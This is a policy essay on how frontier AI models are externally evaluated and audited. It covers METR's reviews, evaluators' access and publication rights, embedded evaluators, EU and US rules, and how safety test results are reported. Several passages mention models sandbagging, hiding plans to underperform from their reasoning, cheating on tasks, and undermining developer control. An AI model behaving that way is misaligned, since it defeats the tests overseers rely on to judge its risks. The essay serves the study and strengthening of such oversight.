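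The evidence against sandbagging depended on OpenAI in a similar way. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. The transcripts would have been weak evidence if training had taught the model to keep any plan to underperform out of its reasoning, and METR had only OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained the model to do this.

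METR also had very little time. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and a later one on 7 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

METR's projection seems to have held. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR later measured about 6 hours for GPT-5.4, or about 13 hours if successes due to cheating are counted. But the projection could have held even if one of the assurances had been wrong.

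OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### What evaluators may see and publish

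These terms were in line with OpenAI's usual contracts. The excerpts it published the same month require evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work. The excerpts also classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An evaluator that found a danger before release therefore couldn't warn the public without OpenAI's consent.

Outside evaluators have gained access to information faster than they have gained the right to publish it. In a July survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. In a pilot review the same year, Anthropic gave METR (2025) internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees. For a later review, described in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had a version of Anthropic's risk report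 with five passages that the public version left out, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR assessed several developers' most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with access to the models' full reasoning. The developers still decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Unlike an external evaluator, an auditor may check a developer's claims and practices without testing the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of whole companies, including their security, internal use of models and safety decisions. They define four assurance levels by how much an auditor must take on trust. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. The second relies less on company statements,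 and they set it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, to work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became common, but which also know from experience where the present arrangements fail.

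OpenAI's playbook covers how to run and report an evaluation. It recommends that evaluators state what claim they are testing, which scaffold and budget they used, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and sandbagging. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, it recommends reporting the result as a lower bound. This good advice would correct many of the faults described in earlier sections. But the playbook doesn't address who selects the evaluator, who pays or who may publish. Under the terms OpenAI set out in November 2025, the company chooses the evaluators, offers all of them payment (which some decline) and approves what they publish.

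OpenAI never makes an evaluator's payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals in which developers hire private, government-licensed organisations to certify them. It argues that certifiers can also compete by being easier to please, even though competition is supposed to improve standards. The essay instead proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it.

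| Proposal | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms of November 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the evaluator declines | The evaluator, as far as OpenAI allows | The evaluator, with OpenAI's approval |
| Brundage and colleagues | Left open, but with standard terms against shopping for a lenient auditor | Left open, with less dependence on the developer | The auditor; the board and executives get the full report, and sometimes regulators do too | The auditor and the company, in summary or with redactions |
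| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of the developer's premiums | The insurer and its experts | Nobody has to, unless the law requires it |

The last two entries for insurance are what one would expect from ordinary insurance, and are not part of the Institute's argument.

In a related article, the Institute for Law & AI explains why an insurer might take more care than its customer. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gains nothing from their safety. A company that insures the whole street pays for every fire, so it has a reason to invest in preventing them. Similarly, an insurer could care about harm that a developer would otherwise leave other people to bear.

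However, an insurer pays only for harm that leads to a successful claim, and only up to the policy's limit. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer pays for 1% of it. Insurers also normally set prices from past claims, and the most severe dangers have led to few or none. An insurer would have a better reason than a hired certifier to want an accurate test, but it would still need somebody to run the test, and that evaluator would need the same access as any other.

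### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for polluters

The best direct evidence on selection and payment comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

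For two years, the researchers moved about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a different audit system. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through reductions by the heaviest polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came mainly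 from incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors.

The researchers changed all the features at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, and some features would carry over better than others.

Central payment would be the easiest arrangement to copy. Developers could pay into a fund that gives evaluators a fixed fee whatever they find. Some evaluators already avoid developers' money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

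Random assignment works best with many auditors of similar skill. Gujarat had enough of them, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and they specialise in different dangers. A biosecurity group, for example, would be poorly suited to assessing a model's ability to sabotage its developer. An independent body could still choose among the qualified groups, which would at least take the choice away from the developer.

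A second team can check the results by rerunning a sample of the tasks if the developer keeps the tested version available. The results are harder to interpret than a second measurement of a chimney's emissions, which have a true level, because two honest teams may get different scores from the same model if one is better at elicitation (drawing out what the model can do). It would be fairer to check whether each team can recover the hidden ability of a password-locked model, which is trained to show that ability only when the prompt contains a password.

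The Gujarat plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could punish them. An AI developer that volunteers for an audit may disagree with the findings and face no such punishment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The rationale is that testing the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't assess by querying a model.

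Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic seems to accept much of this in principle, since its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially.

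The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

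METR has the highest of Anthropic's three planned tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's risk report, is in the lowest tier, so publication rights are weakest for one of the risks that could do the most harm. Anthropic says it will consider expanding these rights after the review.

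OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. As quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says they will receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, unfinished versions of models and training data. The terms differ:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's control.
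- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it takes no payment, that OpenAI approves its staff, and that it may not publish results about models used only inside the company.
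- Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, helping them to monitor and correct training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work.

Critics replied that this was not the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"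 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI described METR's assessment as less extensive than METR had proposed.

The restriction on Transluce seems the most serious of these limits because it keeps the public from learning about the models Apollo's argument concerns. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will at least receive the complete findings.

The agreements make one important improvement on the 2025 contracts by letting evaluators describe what they weren't allowed to see. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. METR's 2025 report identified the assurances METR had taken on trust, and the new reports should also identify the questions OpenAI chose not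 to answer.

### Security, delay, expertise and dependence

Giving more people access to a model increases the risk that its secrets will leak. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could learn how to get past a developer's filters, misuse a version without safeguards, or carry knowledge from one company to another. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key it used to access public models, but METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Outside testers can also lose control of a test, as AISI did in July.

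Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risks of outside access with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened what, and on-site reading rooms. They also suggest interfaces that let evaluators run white-box analyses without holding the weights. These measures protect well against theft, but they do less to protect an evaluator's independence, because the developer runs the building, the computers and the logs.

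Longer assessments take up staff time and can hold up a release. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Delaying publication is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, provided there is a deadline. Evaluators who work alongside the developer during training should cause less delay than those who start when the model is finished. But reports can still arrive late. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so Apollo's four-month assessment may describe models people no longer use.

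Expertise is harder to increase quickly. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most people who understand the safety of frontier models work for the companies that build them. Full access doesn't help a small outside team much if nobody has time to read the material. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

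Evaluators depend on developers for access, and better procedures can't solve that problem. A group that publishes a damaging report may not get access to the next model, and a rival group may then offer gentler terms. Evaluators who refuse payment have the same problem, because they still need access to do their work. Developers can weaken this pressure by signing long-term agreements that they can't cancel over a finding, and by letting someone else choose the evaluator.

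Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, employees who have read about the dismissals may hesitate to tell an evaluator which test to ask for.

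## What overseers require developers to test and disclose

Evaluators who work under a contract depend on a developer's willingness to sign one. A legal requirement is harder to avoid, but it may be minimal. An overseer can require a developer to test in a certain way, to disclose how it tested, or to let someone else check.

Suppose a developer allows 1 million tokens per attempt and reports that its model scored 20% on cyber tasks, well below a threshold of 50%. If the score was low because the budget was too small, a rule requiring a larger budget could have prevented the error, while a rule requiring disclosure of the budget would only have shown readers not to trust the score. If the score was low because the grading program rejected correct answers, and the developer never noticed, neither rule would help much. Somebody else would have to read the transcripts or run the tasks again.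 Outside checks are also the main protection against a developer that misreports what it did.

However, a check is only as strict as the standard it applies. If a developer's policy commits the developer to 1 million tokens per attempt, an auditor who checks compliance with that policy will find nothing wrong with tests that use that amount.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains this requirement in more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the act. A developer that doesn't sign it must comply in some other way.

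The chapter requires signatories to elicit a model's abilities with state-of-the-art techniques, such as extra compute at test time, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, to reduce the risk that they miss an ability or that the model sandbags. At a minimum, their testing must match what realistic attackers could get out of the model, and the tools and scaffolds that signatories expect people to use with it. This minimum is close to the premise about testing effort that a developer needs to claim that a model lacks an ability. For harm a model might do on its own, there is no attacker to match, so the standard depends on what counts as the state of the art.

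Evaluators must also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who look for bugs and refusals that lower the score. The chapter gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time, which is far more than some outside evaluators have had.

Signatories report their evaluations and results to the European Commission's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples would probably expose a model that refuses nearly everything. But if a fault affects one run in 20, five samples have only a 23% chance of including it. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

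The chapter also requires independent external evaluations, with two exemptions. One applies if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The other applies if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full process, a judgment that depends partly on benchmark scores. A developer that elicits a new model poorly may therefore conclude that it is no more capable than the old one and skip the outside evaluation that could have revealed the mistake.

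Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Access to models is probably the most useful of these powers for judging a test, because someone can then repeat the test instead of relying on the developer's account. The Commission will also have to decide what "adequate" and "state of the art" mean in particular cases, and developers will have a reason to argue for the least demanding interpretation.

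### American laws and proposals

The main American measures leave most decisions about testing to the developer.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides how to test | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer | No required annual audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The developer | A private auditor, every year |
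| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | A private auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed verifier |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in House committees | The government, for its own review | The National Security Agency |
| White House Accord | Signed in September; voluntary | The developer | Internal and external auditors |

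The RAISE Act is mainly a disclosure law. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as one of several laws under which developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. These laws can reveal that a developer has no testing plan or a poor one, but they are less likely to reveal that it carried out a good plan badly.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require an annual independent audit of developers' compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin on 1 January 2028. The framework must cover risk assessment, third-party evaluations and the developer's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

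A compliance audit can catch a developer that skips a test it promised to run, but it doesn't establish that the promised tests are adequate. Five of the twelve developers that SaferAI rated had promised nothing about matching the elicitation of realistic attackers, so an auditor would have had little to check on that point.

Two California bills from 2025 concern AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and give developers of certified models some legal protection. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Registration could help exclude dishonest auditors, but it wouldn't establish how large a token budget auditors should demand for their tests.

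Among the American measures, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would do the most to regulate the quality of private assessments. It has two levels of outside review:

- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework. Payment could not depend on the result.
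- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and describe any limits on its access.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its benchmarks, metrics and methods to a new official in the Department of Commerce, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The official would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. This would give a verifier a reason to look for dangers, even though the developer hires it.

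Under the bill's loose standard, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a very useful model justifies considerable danger, and two competent verifiers could disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its risk.

The bill's disclosure rules are also less demanding than they look. A developer would have to publish each assessment of catastrophic risk, its results and the extent of outside involvement, but the bill doesn't mention token budgets, scaffolds or the number of attempts. It forbids developers from knowingly giving a false impression, though an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect a developer that believed in a weak test.

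King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it leaves technical standards to licensed verifiers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology is more doubtful about outside testing in general. She says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The FRONTIER Act includes one such tool. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model.

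According to the same summary, the bill would override closely related state laws, including those in New York and Illinois. If it passed soon, the Illinois audits might never begin, but passage soon looks unlikely. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. On 2 December, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

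The American AI Security Act, a bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Testing models directly could reveal errors that no audit of paperwork would. But developers could release a model if the agency missed its deadline, so a shortage of government testers would weaken the requirement.

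The White House Accord creates no such duty. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. A company could sign it, hire an auditor and still run weak tests.

### What published evaluations leave out

Disclosure rules matter because researchers seldom report these details unprompted. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. The study used a language model to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text where the researchers could get it (4,766 papers). Two people checked the results by coding a sample by hand.

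Of the papers with full text, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% specified whether it was on. Among those that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether it had any tools. The researchers could work out which settings applied in 3,052 papers, and 36 of these (1.2%) reported every setting that applied. That share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those published in 2026.

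Many of the models were also out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points per year.

The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers gave no test date. For those, the researchers assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a known date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Authors who report dates may choose newer models, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily right for the rest. But when the researchers assumed a full year's delay, the gap for the whole set shrank to 3.8 points, which suggests that much of the headline figure depends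 on the assumed delay.

About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. A policymaker who read that "AI" can't do a dangerous task might not realise that the researchers had tested an old model without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor give an illustrative calculation in which nine downgrades reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of the settings, because several steps also switch to a weaker model and six of the nine are estimates from other comparisons.

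The audit didn't cover developers' safety reports, which at least name the model. But other published evaluations omit similar details. McFadyen and colleagues found many that didn't state a token limit.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors. Its three core items are the exact model version, the level of capability the paper claims to measure, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these would take about two sentences. A safety claim needs more detail, including the budget and the number of attempts.

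STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a better fit for safety reports. It covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain how each test relates to the threat, how they elicited and graded the answers, what human or other baseline they used, and how the results led to their conclusion. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. The guidance is voluntary and does not cover trials with people or expert red-teaming, which many safety claims rely on.

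### Fixed and flexible requirements

A fixed requirement, such as a set list of tasks with 10 million tokens per attempt, lets outsiders compare a new model's capabilities with the last one's and prevents a developer from weakening the test when a launch is near. But fixed methods go out of date quickly. If a law had set the limit at 2.5 million tokens, a developer could have complied fully by reporting the 2-hour cyber time horizon that AISI found at that limit, even though a larger token budget gave 14 hours.

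A flexible requirement can keep up with such changes, but it is harder to enforce. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which models OpenAI's policy covered because the wording was ambiguous, and a phrase such as "state-of-the-art elicitation" is at least as ambiguous. Licensed verifiers might also use different methods, which would make their results hard to compare and let developers choose the verifier with the easiest test.

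It seems best to keep disclosure requirements the same and let the testing methods change. A budget or scaffold can become obsolete, but readers will still need to know which one the testers used. Overseers could also require two runs: one with a common set-up that changes only once a year, to allow comparisons between models, and one with the best set-up the testers can build, to support the rule-out claim. This would cost more, although the common run could be fairly small.

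### A threshold claim rewritten

A developer might publish this sentence about an invented model:

> Model M did not reach the threshold for dangerous cyber capability.

Readers can't tell from this whether the model came close or whether the test was any good. A fuller version could be quite short:

> Company staff tested the released version of Model M from 3 to 28 October, with its misuse filters off and reasoning at the highest setting. They did not fine-tune it. The threshold, set before testing, was an average success rate of 50% on 60 private capture-the-flag tasks. The model had ten attempts at each task and up to 20 million tokens per attempt. It used a ReAct scaffold with a command line and a Python interpreter, but no internet access. It succeeded in 210 of 600 attempts, or 35%, with a 95% interval of 25% to 45% that accounts for repeated attempts at the same task. It solved 33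 tasks at least once. The success rate was 29% at 10 million tokens and 35% at 20 million, so it was still rising at the limit. Three tasks were impossible to solve because of a broken server. The 30 attempts at those tasks count as failures, as do 24 refusals on other tasks. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

Readers can now check the conclusion themselves. Leaving out the broken tasks and counting every refusal as a success raises the score to 234 out of 570, or 41%, so the faults alone don't put the model over the threshold.

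The token budget is a bigger problem. The last doubling of the budget added 6 points, or about 20 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the original score would reach 50% at roughly 110 million tokens, and the corrected score at under 60 million. The curve might flatten before then, but the company hasn't shown that it would. The company can fairly claim that the model scored below the threshold with 20 million tokens, but not that a well-funded attacker would get the same result.

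The number of attempts matters too. With ten attempts per task, the model solved 55% of the tasks at least once. If the company is worried about attackers who can keep trying, an average success rate may be the wrong basis for its threshold.

Publishing these figures would give an attacker little help. Other details could be dangerous, such as the prompts or training examples that overcame the model's refusals, a scaffold built for hacking, or the kinds of request that the filters miss. In biology, even a list of the steps on which the model gave useful advice could help somebody plan an attack. Publishing the tasks and solutions would also spoil the test for later models.

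A developer can describe such material in general terms and give the full version to a regulator or an outside evaluator. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach to developers' published reports. A developer could remove sensitive information, but would have to describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and send the complete report to the Department of Commerce. The bill also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, and a developer might try to claim its token budget as one. The department could prevent this by listing the details that developers must always publish. For a few tasks, the success curve itself may be sensitive because it shows roughly how much an attack would cost. The developer could then publish the average over all tasks and give the separate curves only to the regulator.
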